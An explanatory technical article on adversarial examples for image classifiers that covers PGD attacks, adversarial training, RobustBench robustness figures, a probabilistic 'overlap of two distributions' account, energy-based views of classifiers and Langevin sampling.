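# Adversarial examples as the overlap of two distributions: a probabilistic account of why classifiers are fooled

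## What an adversarial example is, and the claim that it comes from an overlap

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, without changing its true class, so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. Most research on the subject uses images, such as those in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness between 0 and 255, which makes 3,072 numbers. An ordinary neural network will very probably label a CIFAR-10 photograph of a horse "horse". An attacker who knows how the network works can almost certainly change that label by shifting each number up or down by at most 8, while a person normally still sees a horse, perhaps a slightly grainy one. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained network that labels 94.78% of unaltered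 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 0.0% under attacks of this size.

*Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, 2023), which appeared at NeurIPS in 2024, proposes that an adversarial example comes from the overlap of two probability distributions, one concentrated near the original image and the other concentrated where the classifier errs.

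### Classifiers, losses and distances

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$ and returns one label from a fixed list. For images, $x$ is a list of $d$ brightness values, usually rescaled from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, so a change of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. The classifiers here are neural networks, which *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) builds up from neurons. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed "activation" function. Each layer of neurons passes its outputs to the next. Training adjusts the weights and constants, together called $\theta$, until the network's outputs fit a set of labelled examples.

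The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit $z_y(x)$, and the classifier returns the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}}.$$

Suppose there were only three classes and the horse photograph got logits of 2 for horse, 1 for deer and 0 for dog. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The cross-entropy loss $f(x, y)$ is minus the natural logarithm of the probability for a stated label $y$, which gives 0.41 for "horse", 1.41 for "deer" and 2.41 for "dog". The loss approaches zero as the probability of the stated label approaches 1, and it has no upper limit. Training changes $\theta$ to lower the average loss on the correct labels. An attacker uses the same loss but holds $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$.

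An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, so the attacker raises $f(x, y_{\text{ori}})$, the loss on the true label. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, such as "frog" for an image of a horse, so the attacker lowers $f(x, y_{\text{tar}})$, the loss on that label.

"Slightly" also needs a measure. The $L_1$ distance is the sum of the absolute changes in all the numbers, the $L_2$ distance is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the $L_\infty$ distance is the largest single change. If an attacker alters three brightness values by 3, 4 and 0 steps, the distances are 7, 5 and 4. With thousands of numbers, the distances can differ so much that an image is close to the original on one measure and well outside the limit on another. Shifting all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 gives an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.031 but an $L_2$ distance of 1.74,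 more than three times the usual $L_2$ limit of 0.5 in CIFAR-10 benchmarks.

### Attacks, and training against them

Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced adversarial examples in work published in 2014. As Zhang, Zhang and Wischik restate the problem, the attacker would ideally find the nearest image that gets the target label:

$$\min_{x \in [0,1]^d} \mathcal{D}(x_{\text{ori}}, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x) = y_{\text{tar}},$$

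where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distance and $C(x)$ the classifier's label. The condition makes this hard. A label either flips or it doesn't, so a search gets no hint that it is getting warmer. Szegedy and colleagues therefore swapped the condition for a penalty:

$$\min_{x \in [0,1]^d} \; c_1\, \mathcal{D}(x_{\text{ori}}, x) + c_2\, f(x, y_{\text{tar}}),$$

with positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. The loss changes gradually as the image changes, so a standard optimiser can follow it downhill (they recommended one called L-BFGS, restricted to valid brightness values). For the untargeted case, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, put $-f(x, y_{\text{ori}})$ in place of the second loss. Only the ratio of the constants affects where the minimum lies. If $c_1$ is too large relative to $c_2$, the cheapest answer is the original image, barely touched and still correctly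 labelled; if it is too small, the answer can drift until the picture no longer shows a horse.

Most later attacks set a fixed budget for the change instead of charging for distance. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues developed. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget and computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each brightness value, how fast the loss would rise if that value went up. Each value then moves a small step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and the attacker clips ("projects") anything that has left the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ back into it:

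$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\!\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha\, \operatorname{sign} \nabla_x f(x^{(t)}, y_{\text{ori}})\right).$$

The "descent" in the name is descent on the negative of the loss. Using only the sign of the gradient suits an $L_\infty$ budget because it lets every value move the full distance, however little that value contributes. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255, which is more than enough to cross the allowed range from one edge to the other.

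Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. In its standard form it is a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x_{\text{ori}},\, y_{\text{ori}})} \left[ \max_{x \in \mathcal{S}(x_{\text{ori}})} f(x, y_{\text{ori}}; \theta) \right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the data. For each batch of images the trainer runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and repeats. With a ten-step attack, Bartoldson and colleagues put the cost of each training iteration at nine times the ordinary one. PGD also only approximates the inner maximum. A network can therefore learn to withstand the attack it trains on and stay open to a stronger one, a particular danger for cheap variants that cut the number of attack steps. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss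 Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast training method that collapsed in about half of its runs until the addition of a safeguard.

### How robust image classifiers are now

Claims of robustness have often proved wrong. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Athalye and colleagues circumvented seven of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference. Those seven made gradients useless to an attacker but did not remove the errors. Tramèr and colleagues later broke all thirteen defences they tried. Adversarial training has held up, although robustness to one kind of perturbation does not carry over to others.

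The common test for CIFAR-10 is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are refinements of PGD, one looks for the nearest misclassified point, and one uses only the network's output scores, not its gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail. The measured accuracy is an upper limit on true worst-case accuracy, since a better attack could fool the network on more images.

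*MeanSparse* (2024) has the highest standard AutoAttack score at the 8/255 budget, 75.28% from June 2024, but that score overstates the model's robustness. *MeanSparse* takes the adversarially trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues and adds an operation before every activation function that suppresses variation in internal features when they are close to their training-set average. The operation is flat in that range, so it gives gradient-based attacks no useful gradient. When PGD-style attacks use a smooth substitute for the operation to compute gradients, they reduce accuracy to 73.10%, according to RobustBench. This is below the 73.71% of the same network without the operation, which RobustBench ranks first.

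A better candidate for the record is the vision transformer (a network built on attention instead of convolution) that Wu, Song and colleagues describe in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025). It scored 74.97% with ordinary adversarial training on a mixture of real and synthetic images. It is not on the leaderboard, so it has not had the same outside scrutiny.

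| Classifier | Unaltered images | Standard AutoAttack | Best attack listed by RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| *MeanSparse*, 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% | not listed |

The best current figure is roughly 75%, and it has barely moved in two years. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, checked the leaderboard in July 2026 and found 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, none published after 2024. In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, reported 76.63% for a network that starts each run from random internal states and never trains on adversarial examples. They used a variant of AutoAttack for randomised models and say that the result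 is not directly comparable. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, explain that RobustBench excludes defences of this kind because adaptive attacks so often break them.

These scores also come from very large training runs. The 73.71% network trained on 300 million synthetic images. ResNet-18, a small standard network, reaches 50.45% with the safeguarded fast method of November 2026. Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, where Bunzel found that the 98 models average 12.0 percentage points below the best non-robust classifier and 7.6 points below a non-robust network of the same or similar design.

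100% robust accuracy may not be the right target. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% regardless of computing power. They then showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy under AutoAttack also levels off near 90%. In about a tenth of cases the original label no longer fit the image, as with a CIFAR-10 horse that people no longer agreed was a horse. Such an image is not an adversarial example by the definition above. The 8/255 limit is only a proxy for the true class staying the same, and it sometimes fails.

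### Densities, and how far apart two of them are

A probability distribution over two outcomes is a pair of numbers that add up to 1. Images vary continuously, and a continuous distribution gives any one exact image a probability of zero, so we use a probability density instead. This is a nonnegative function $p(x)$ whose integral over a region is the probability that an image falls in that region. Its integral over the whole space is 1, but its value at a point can exceed 1. For example, the density of a distribution confined to an interval of length 0.1 has an average height of 10 over that interval.

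The most familiar density is the Gaussian, or bell curve. Centred on a point $\mu$ with spread $\sigma$, it is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - \mu \rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

so it is highest at $\mu$ and falls off with the square of the $L_2$ distance. The number $Z$ is the normalising constant, the integral of the exponential over the whole space, and dividing by it makes the total probability 1. In one dimension with $\sigma = 1$, $Z$ is $\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 2.51. Any positive function with a finite integral becomes a density in the same way, and authors often leave $Z$ out and write $p(x) \propto \dots$, "proportional to". For a Gaussian there is a formula for $Z$. For a function that runs through a neural network there generally isn't one, and brute force is hopeless: trying ten values for each of 3,072 numbers would take $10^{3072}$ evaluations.

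The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

Let $P$ be a fair coin and $Q$ a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Then $\mathrm{KL}(P \| Q) = 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$. If $Q$ lands heads 99% of the time, the divergence rises to 1.61, and if $Q$ is also fair, it is zero. The order matters, since $\mathrm{KL}(Q \| P)$ for the 90% coin is 0.37. $\mathrm{KL}(P \| Q)$ is large when $Q$ gives little probability to something that happens often under $P$. For densities, an integral replaces the sum.

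### The overlap claim

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik turn each half of Szegedy's penalised problem into a density over images. The distance term becomes the distance distribution, $p_{\text{dis}}$, which is highest at the original image; with squared $L_2$ distance it is a Gaussian centred there. The loss term becomes the victim distribution, $p_{\text{vic}}$, which is high where the classifier (the "victim") makes the mistake the attacker wants. Multiplying the two and normalising gives the adversarial distribution, $p_{\text{adv}}$, and an adversarial example is a sample from it. The untouched horse photograph has high density under $p_{\text{dis}}$ and low density under $p_{\text{vic}}$, while the reverse is true of a real photograph of a frog. An altered horse photograph that the classifier labels "frog" has fairly high density under both, so the product is relatively high for such images.

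For attacks, this mostly restates an existing approach in terms of probability. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so anyone who adds a distance penalty to a loss can rewrite the result as a product of two distributions. The benefit is that an attacker can then replace either factor with something other than a Gaussian or a standard loss.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir extended the idea to defence in September 2026. They reason that if adversarial examples come from the overlap, pushing the two distributions apart should make such examples harder to find and the classifier more robust. The original image and the choice of distance fix $p_{\text{dis}}$, so training can only move $p_{\text{vic}}$, which it does by changing the classifier. They measure the separation by $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{dis}} \| p_{\text{vic}})$ and, with a correction term, relate it to probabilistic robustness,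 the probability that the classifier still labels a randomly perturbed copy of the image correctly.

Unlike the rewriting of attacks, this claim could be wrong, or right only for some kinds of robustness. KL divergence averages over all the images that $p_{\text{dis}}$ makes likely. Two distributions can move apart by this measure while a small region of misclassified images remains close to the original image, and an attacker running PGD needs to find only one point in that region.

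## The two distributions and their product

To turn a penalty into a density, put a minus sign in front of it and exponentiate. For the distance penalty, this gives

$$p_{\text{dis}}(x; x_{\text{ori}}) = \frac{1}{Z_{\text{dis}}} \exp\!\big(-c_1\, \mathcal{D}(x_{\text{ori}}, x)\big),$$

which peaks at the original image and falls by a factor of $e$ each time the penalty rises by 1.

With squared $L_2$ distance, the exponent is $-c_1$ times the sum of the squared changes. Since the exponential of a sum is a product, each brightness value gets its own independent Gaussian noise, with variance $\sigma^2 = 1/(2c_1)$. For example, $c_1 = 200$ gives $\sigma = 0.05$, or about 13 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Even with noise this small, samples are not close to the original photograph, because the 3,072 small changes in a CIFAR-10 image add up to an $L_2$ distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{3072}$,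 or 2.8.

The plain $L_1$ distance gives each value a Laplace distribution instead, with a sharper peak, longer tails and an average change of $1/c_1$. With $L_\infty$ distance, the density depends only on the largest change. This is nearly the same as a fixed budget when there are thousands of values. With $c_1 = 97{,}920$ on a CIFAR-10 image, the largest change in a sample averages 8/255 and rarely strays from that by more than 5%, while the other changes spread evenly below it. (All these densities lose whatever part of them falls outside the valid brightness range.)

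### Two victim distributions

For a targeted attack, Zhang and colleagues define the victim distribution in the first theorem of their 2024 attack paper as

$$p_{\text{vic}}(x; y_{\text{tar}}) \propto \exp\!\big(-c_2\, f(x, y_{\text{tar}})\big).$$

A later passage omits the minus sign from the exponent. With cross-entropy loss, this would favour the images to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability of "frog". The omission is a misprint, since the theorem, its proof and both sampling algorithms include the minus sign.

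The 2026 defence paper by Zhang and colleagues adds the untargeted form,

$$p_{\text{vic}}(x; y_{\text{ori}}) \propto \exp\!\big(+c_2\, f(x, y_{\text{ori}})\big).$$

Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of a probability, so both exponentials simplify:

$$e^{-c_2 f(x,\, y_{\text{tar}})} = P(y_{\text{tar}} \mid x)^{c_2}, \qquad e^{+c_2 f(x,\, y_{\text{ori}})} = \frac{1}{P(y_{\text{ori}} \mid x)^{c_2}}.$$

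The targeted $p_{\text{vic}}$ is therefore the classifier's probability for the target label, raised to the power $c_2$ and normalised. The untargeted $p_{\text{vic}}$ instead uses the reciprocal of the probability for the true label.

Both expressions have a finite integral over the pixel cube $[0,1]^d$, which contains every valid image and has volume 1. The targeted expression lies between 0 and 1 everywhere, so its integral over the cube does too. The untargeted expression is at least 1 everywhere. A neural network's loss is continuous and the cube is closed and bounded, so the loss has a finite maximum $M$ on the cube, and the integral lies between 1 and $e^{c_2 M}$. The restriction to the cube is necessary because the untargeted expression's integral over all of space would be infinite.

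The adversarial distribution is the normalised product:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{dis}}(x)\, p_{\text{vic}}(x)}{\int p_{\text{dis}}(u)\, p_{\text{vic}}(u)\, du}.$$

### Why only the targeted form is a posterior

Bayes' rule starts from a prior, which is a density for $x$ before any evidence comes in. It multiplies the prior by the probability of the evidence given $x$ and normalises the result to get the posterior. At $c_2 = 1$, the targeted $p_{\text{adv}}$ has exactly this form, with $p_{\text{dis}}$ as the prior and "the label is frog" as the evidence:

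$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{dis}}(x)\, P(\text{frog} \mid x)}{\int p_{\text{dis}}(u)\, P(\text{frog} \mid u)\, du}.$$

This corresponds to a simple procedure. We add noise from $p_{\text{dis}}$ to a horse photograph, then pick a label at random using the classifier's own probabilities. If the label is "frog", we keep the noisy photograph. Otherwise, we throw it away and start again from the original. The photographs we keep are exact samples from $p_{\text{adv}}$. The integral in the denominator is the proportion we keep, which equals the average probability that the classifier gives to "frog" on noisy copies of the horse. At $c_2 = 2$, two independent label draws must both be "frog", and so on for larger whole numbers.

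This average differs from the error rate. A classifier that gives "frog" a probability of 0.1 and "horse" 0.9 on every noisy copy has an average of 0.1 but never makes a mistake.

The untargeted form can't be read this way, because $1/P(\text{horse} \mid x)$ is at least 1 and so can't be a probability. Dividing it by its largest value on the cube would bring it to at most 1, but the scale would then depend on the image in the cube with the highest loss, and the result still wouldn't be the classifier's probability of any event. The posterior for "any label except horse" would use $1 - P(\text{horse} \mid x)$.

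The choice of weighting can matter a lot. Suppose "horse" gets a probability of 0.999 on 99% of noisy copies and 0.4 on the remaining 1%, where "frog" wins with 0.6. Weighting by $1 - P$ makes the misclassified copies 86% of $p_{\text{adv}}$. Weighting by $1/P$ makes them 2.5%, because a misclassified copy counts 2.5 times as much as a correctly classified one, but there are 99 times as many correctly classified copies.

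### A linear example

Take a classifier with only two labels and a straight decision boundary. Let $u$ be the distance moved from the original photograph in the direction that favours "frog" fastest, and let the logit for "frog" minus the logit for "horse" be

$$m = 40u - 8.$$

The classifier gives the original photograph a 0.03% chance of being a frog, and the label flips at $u = 0.2$. We set $c_1 = 200$, so the noise has $\sigma = 0.05$, and we ignore the edges of the cube.

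The loss on "frog" is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$. Well inside the horse region this is very close to $-m = 8 - 40u$, a straight line. Multiplying the Gaussian by $p_{\text{vic}}$ and completing the square gives

$$e^{-200u^2} \cdot e^{40 c_2 u} \;\propto\; e^{-200(u - 0.1 c_2)^2}.$$

This is the same Gaussian with its centre moved by $0.1\,c_2$ and its width unchanged. In general, wherever the loss is roughly linear,

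$$p_{\text{adv}} \approx \mathcal{N}\!\big(x_{\text{ori}} - c_2 \sigma^2\, \nabla_x f(x_{\text{ori}}, y_{\text{tar}}),\; \sigma^2 I\big),$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ denotes a Gaussian with the given centre and variance. The noise in every direction at right angles to the gradient stays as it was. At $c_2 = 1$ the shift is 0.1, which is tiny beside the total noise of 2.8, so a sample would look almost exactly like an ordinary noisy copy.

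Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this result for diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. Each step draws from a narrow Gaussian, so the loss is nearly linear across it and multiplying by $p_{\text{vic}}$ only moves the Gaussian's centre.

Nearer the boundary, the approximation fails in opposite ways for the two kinds of attack. For the targeted attack, the loss flattens out once the classifier starts to predict "frog", so moving a sample further barely lowers the loss. At $c_2 = 4$, the linear formula puts the centre at 0.4, but the true centre is exactly on the boundary, at 0.2, and the distribution is less than half as wide as the original noise.

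For the untargeted attack, the loss on "horse" is almost flat around the original photograph and becomes steep only beyond the boundary. At $c_2 = 1$, the weight is $1/P(\text{horse} \mid x) = 1 + e^m$, so the product is exactly the original Gaussian plus a second one, centred at 0.1, with a relative weight of $e^{-6}$, or 0.0025. Nearly all the samples are plain noise at this setting, but at $c_2 = 4$ they split into two groups.

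| Distribution | $c_2$ | Position of samples along $u$ | Labelled "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p_{\text{dis}}$ alone | none | around 0 | 0.003% |
| Targeted $p_{\text{adv}}$ | 1 | around 0.1 | 0.8% |
| Targeted $p_{\text{adv}}$ | 4 | tightly around 0.2 | 50% |
| Untargeted $p_{\text{adv}}$ | 1 | around 0 | 0.009% |
| Untargeted $p_{\text{adv}}$ | 4 | half around 0, half around 0.4 | 50% |

A sample from $p_{\text{adv}}$ is therefore not always an adversarial example, and with small $c_2$ it usually isn't. In their MNIST attack, Zhang and colleagues discard the samples that don't fool the classifier. In this example, the classifier's average probability for "frog" on noisy copies is 0.23%, about seventy times the proportion of copies it labels "frog".

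### What the victim distribution looks like on MNIST

Zhang and colleagues sampled from the targeted $p_{\text{vic}}$ alone, with no original image, for two classifiers trained on MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of handwritten digits. They used Langevin dynamics, a random walk that drifts towards higher density. Samples from the ordinarily trained classifier showed only vague digit shapes, while those from the adversarially trained one were legible digits. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the adversarially trained classifier relies more on what a digit means to people, which is consistent with it being harder to attack.

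The digits in the figure can't be typical samples from $p_{\text{vic}}$ unless $c_2$ is large. At $c_2 = 1$, the ten label probabilities add up to 1 for every image, so the ten labels' normalising constants also add up to 1 and average 0.1. A label with a constant of 0.1 has a density of at most 10, compared with 1 everywhere on the cube for uniformly random static. If legible digits filled a billionth of the cube, they could make up at most one sample in a hundred million, and they surely fill far less than that. Exact samples at $c_2 = 1$ would therefore nearly always look like static. The digits in the figure must depend heavily on how the random walk was run, for example with less noise than the theory requires. They show that the adversarially trained network's loss gradient leads towards digit shapes, but not that its $p_{\text{vic}}$ consists of digits.

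The same caution applies to the samples from the full product. These used test digits as originals and "1" as the target, with $c_1 = 0.001$ and $c_2 = 0.01$, and showed traces of both the original digit and a 1. But two MNIST images with brightness between 0 and 1 are at most 28 apart in $L_2$ distance, so the distance factor never drops below $e^{-0.028}$, or 0.97. Taken literally, these constants give an almost flat density. Either the brightness scale was different or, again, the walk used less noise than the formula specifies.

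The altered digit should still look like the original, so the visible trace of a 1 was a problem for the attack. For their main MNIST experiments, Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced cross-entropy with a loss from Carlini and Wagner, the amount by which the largest other logit exceeds the target's, or zero if the target's is already the largest. This makes $p_{\text{vic}}$ flat wherever the classifier already returns the target label, so looking any more like a 1 does not increase a sample's probability under $p_{\text{vic}}$. They kept cross-entropy for ImageNet, a much more varied collection of photographs, where they judged the classifier's ability to generate images to be weaker.

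### Classifiers as energy-based models

An energy-based model is a density written as $p(x) = e^{-E(x)}/Z$, where a low "energy" $E$ means a high density. Both $p_{\text{dis}}$ and $p_{\text{vic}}$ fit this description, with the penalties as energies. But there is another way to get a density from a classifier, and researchers have studied it much more. Grathwohl and colleagues proposed it in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019). They treat minus each logit as the energy of an image together with a label, which gives

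$$E(x, y) = -z_y(x), \qquad E(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k(x)}.$$

The first is the joint energy. The second, the marginal energy, gives a density for the image regardless of label. It depends on the overall level of the logits, which classification ignores. With the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0, the marginal energy is −2.41. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the label probabilities unchanged but lowers the marginal energy to −7.41, which makes the model's density for the image 148 times as high.

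Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, use the identity

$$f(x, y) = E(x, y) - E(x),$$

which for the horse photograph is $-2 + 2.41 = 0.41$, as before. It follows that the targeted $p_{\text{vic}}$ at $c_2 = 1$ is proportional to $p(x, y_{\text{tar}})/p(x)$. The model's density for frog images would be proportional to $p(x, \text{frog})$ alone. Dividing by $p(x)$ removes any preference for images that are plausible overall, which is why $p_{\text{vic}}$ can spread across static that the classifier happens to label "frog".

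The identity also predicts how attacks change energy. An untargeted attack increases the loss, so it raises the joint energy of the true label and lowers the marginal energy. A targeted attack lowers the joint energy of the target label and raises the marginal energy. Mirza and colleagues confirmed this on a non-robust CIFAR-10 network. Untargeted PGD produced images that were much more probable under the model than the real photographs, while a targeted variant made them less probable. An attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares logits directly, barely changed the marginal energy. The change in marginal energy therefore depends on the attacker's loss, and adversarial examples have no characteristic energy.

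This conflicts with a common explanation, defended in *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), that adversarial changes almost always move images into regions of low density. But the paper's plots show the joint energy with the true label, which rises whenever an attack lowers the true-label logit, so they are weak evidence that the image has become less plausible overall. The 2024 measurements of marginal energy, which does bear on overall plausibility, contradict the paper's claim for untargeted PGD.

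### Energy gaps and robustness

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much the energy changed between each CIFAR-10 image and its attacked copy. Their comparison includes TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked images, and two joint energy-based models (JEM and the later SADAJEM), which learn to classify and generate images at once. Their own method, EB-JDAT, trains on clean and adversarial images together and directly reduces the energy gap between them.

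| Model | Mean energy gap | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.18 | 0.06% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.28% |
| SADAJEM | 2.66 | 43.64% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 1.46 | 55.08% |
| TRADES | 1.01 | 56.10% |
| EB-JDAT | 0.89 | 66.12% |

The order is perfect, but an energy gap alone can't measure robustness. Dividing every logit of the ordinary network by ten would shrink its gap to about 1 without changing any of its predicted labels. The JEM row also shows that robustness and generative ability are not the same, since JEM is trained explicitly to model images and still fails on most attacked ones.

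The EB-JDAT results are also odd, because Jiang and colleagues report 68.76% under AutoAttack but only 66.12% under PGD. AutoAttack includes stronger versions of PGD, so the same network shouldn't do better against AutoAttack. The two figures may come from different training runs or attack settings. Even the higher figure is below the record of about 75%.

A better test is to penalise the gap and see whether robustness improves. *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2025) did this with a ResNet-18. Adding the penalty to standard adversarial training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 49.03% to 55.02% under PGD, but only from 45.37% to 47.67% under AutoAttack. TRADES, without the penalty, reached 49.46% under AutoAttack. The penalty helped a low-compute, one-step training method much more, raising its accuracy to 42.88% under AutoAttack after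 it had collapsed to 0%. So a smooth energy surface probably helps, mainly by preventing training failures, but it does not account for most of a network's robustness.

### Generating images with a robust classifier

*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* points out that adversarial training resembles the training of energy-based models. Both follow gradients to find images that strongly activate part of the network, then adjust the weights to reduce that activation. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Zhu et al., 2021) uses energy to explain why robust classifiers can generate images, and finds that adversarial training flattens the energy around real data.

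Generated images are usually judged by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares their statistics with those of real images and is lower for better matches. Mirza and colleagues got an FID of 30.74 on CIFAR-10 from a robust classifier that had not been trained as a generator, against 38.4 for JEM and 9.41 for SADAJEM. Their random walk started from a blurry image built from the main patterns of variation in the training photographs of the desired class. With another robust classifier, starting from random noise gave an FID of 357.21, and starting from a Gaussian fitted to each class gave 64.98. Much of the quality therefore came from the real photographs used to build the starting image. These starting images also limited variety, and most of the generated cars were red. In 2025, Mirza and colleagues built each starting image from a small set of similar photographs, which made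 the results more varied but worsened the FID to 49.79.

Greater robustness did not reliably mean better images. Among networks trained against $L_\infty$ attacks, an older one with 49.25% robust accuracy had an FID of 72.15 (lower is better), while one with 70.69% had 97.38. For $L_2$ training, the newer method did better, with an FID of 30.74 compared with 45.19 for the older one. These experiments also used the joint energy of the desired class, so they give direct evidence about $p(x, y)$ but not about $p_{\text{vic}}$.

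A classifier can become a strong generator if it is also trained as one. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines ordinary adversarial training with a second task, training the network to give real images lower energy than fakes. PGD produces the fakes by altering unrelated images to lower their energy. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, the model matched the image quality of VAR-d16, a dedicated generator that builds each image in sequence, and beat two established diffusion models.

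The method learns which images are realistic, but not how common each kind is. Yin and colleagues show that at the optimum, all real images have the same marginal energy, and each logit equals the logarithm of the true label probability. Among realistic images, the model's density for a class is therefore proportional to $P(y \mid x)$, just like the targeted $p_{\text{vic}}$ at $c_2 = 1$. But the second task also trains the network to give unrealistic images high energy, so static no longer counts as a frog merely because "frog" is its most probable label.

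## Sampling adversarial examples, and replacing pixel distance with a learned distribution

Zhang and colleagues draw samples from $p_{\text{adv}}$ with Langevin dynamics, the same random walk that produced their MNIST pictures of $p_{\text{vic}}$. The energy is the penalised score from Szegedy and colleagues,

$$L(x) = c_1\, \mathcal{D}(x_{\text{ori}}, x) + c_2\, f(x, y_{\text{tar}}).$$

Plain gradient descent on this score moves downhill until it stops. Langevin dynamics adds fresh noise at every step:

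$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\!\left(x_t - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2} \nabla L(x_t) + \varepsilon z_t\right), \qquad z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ sets the step size and $\Pi$ clips brightness values to the range 0 to 1. The walker never stops moving, but the probability of finding it in any given region settles to a fixed value.

### Why the walk settles to a known density

Imagine a large crowd of walkers on a line, with density $p(x)$. The gradient term carries them downhill, which gives a flow of $-\tfrac12\, p\, \frac{dL}{dx}$ if each step counts as a time of $\varepsilon^2$. The noise spreads them from crowded places to emptier ones, which gives a flow of $-\tfrac12 \frac{dp}{dx}$. The crowd stops changing when the two flows cancel:

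$$p\,\frac{dL}{dx} + \frac{dp}{dx} = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{d \ln p}{dx} = -\frac{dL}{dx}, \quad\text{and}\quad p \propto e^{-L}.$$

The same argument works in 3,072 dimensions. The walk uses only the gradient of $L$, and the normalising constant $Z$ doesn't affect that gradient, so there is no need to compute $Z$.

Because $e^{-L}$ is proportional to $p_{\text{dis}}$ times $p_{\text{vic}}$, a Langevin attack on the penalised problem draws from $p_{\text{adv}}$, which is the first theorem of the 2024 attack paper. Zhang and colleagues rely on a 2021 result by Andrew Lamperski to show that the attack converges with clipping included.

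The theorem requires small steps and a long walk. For the linear horse-and-frog classifier, where $p_{\text{dis}}$ has $\sigma = 0.05$, a step size of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ makes the sample variance 1% too large in a direction that the classifier ignores. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the excess is 33%, and at 0.1 the walk doesn't settle unless clipping limits it. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the starting point stops mattering within a couple of hundred steps if the density has a single peak. But the untargeted $p_{\text{adv}}$ at $c_2 = 4$ has two equal groups of samples with a sparse gap between them, and crossing that gap takes about 40,000 steps on average. A shorter walk would mostly sample the group nearer its starting point.

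### Temperature

The formula ties the size of the noise to the size of the gradient step. Attackers can also set them separately, as Zhang and colleagues do in the sampler of their 2026 defence paper. With a gradient step of $\eta$ and noise of size $s$, the walk settles to

$$p(x) \propto e^{-L(x)/\tau}, \qquad \tau = \frac{s^2}{2\eta},$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling both $c_1$ and $c_2$. The temperature therefore determines how tightly samples gather around the lowest-scoring image, but not which image that is.

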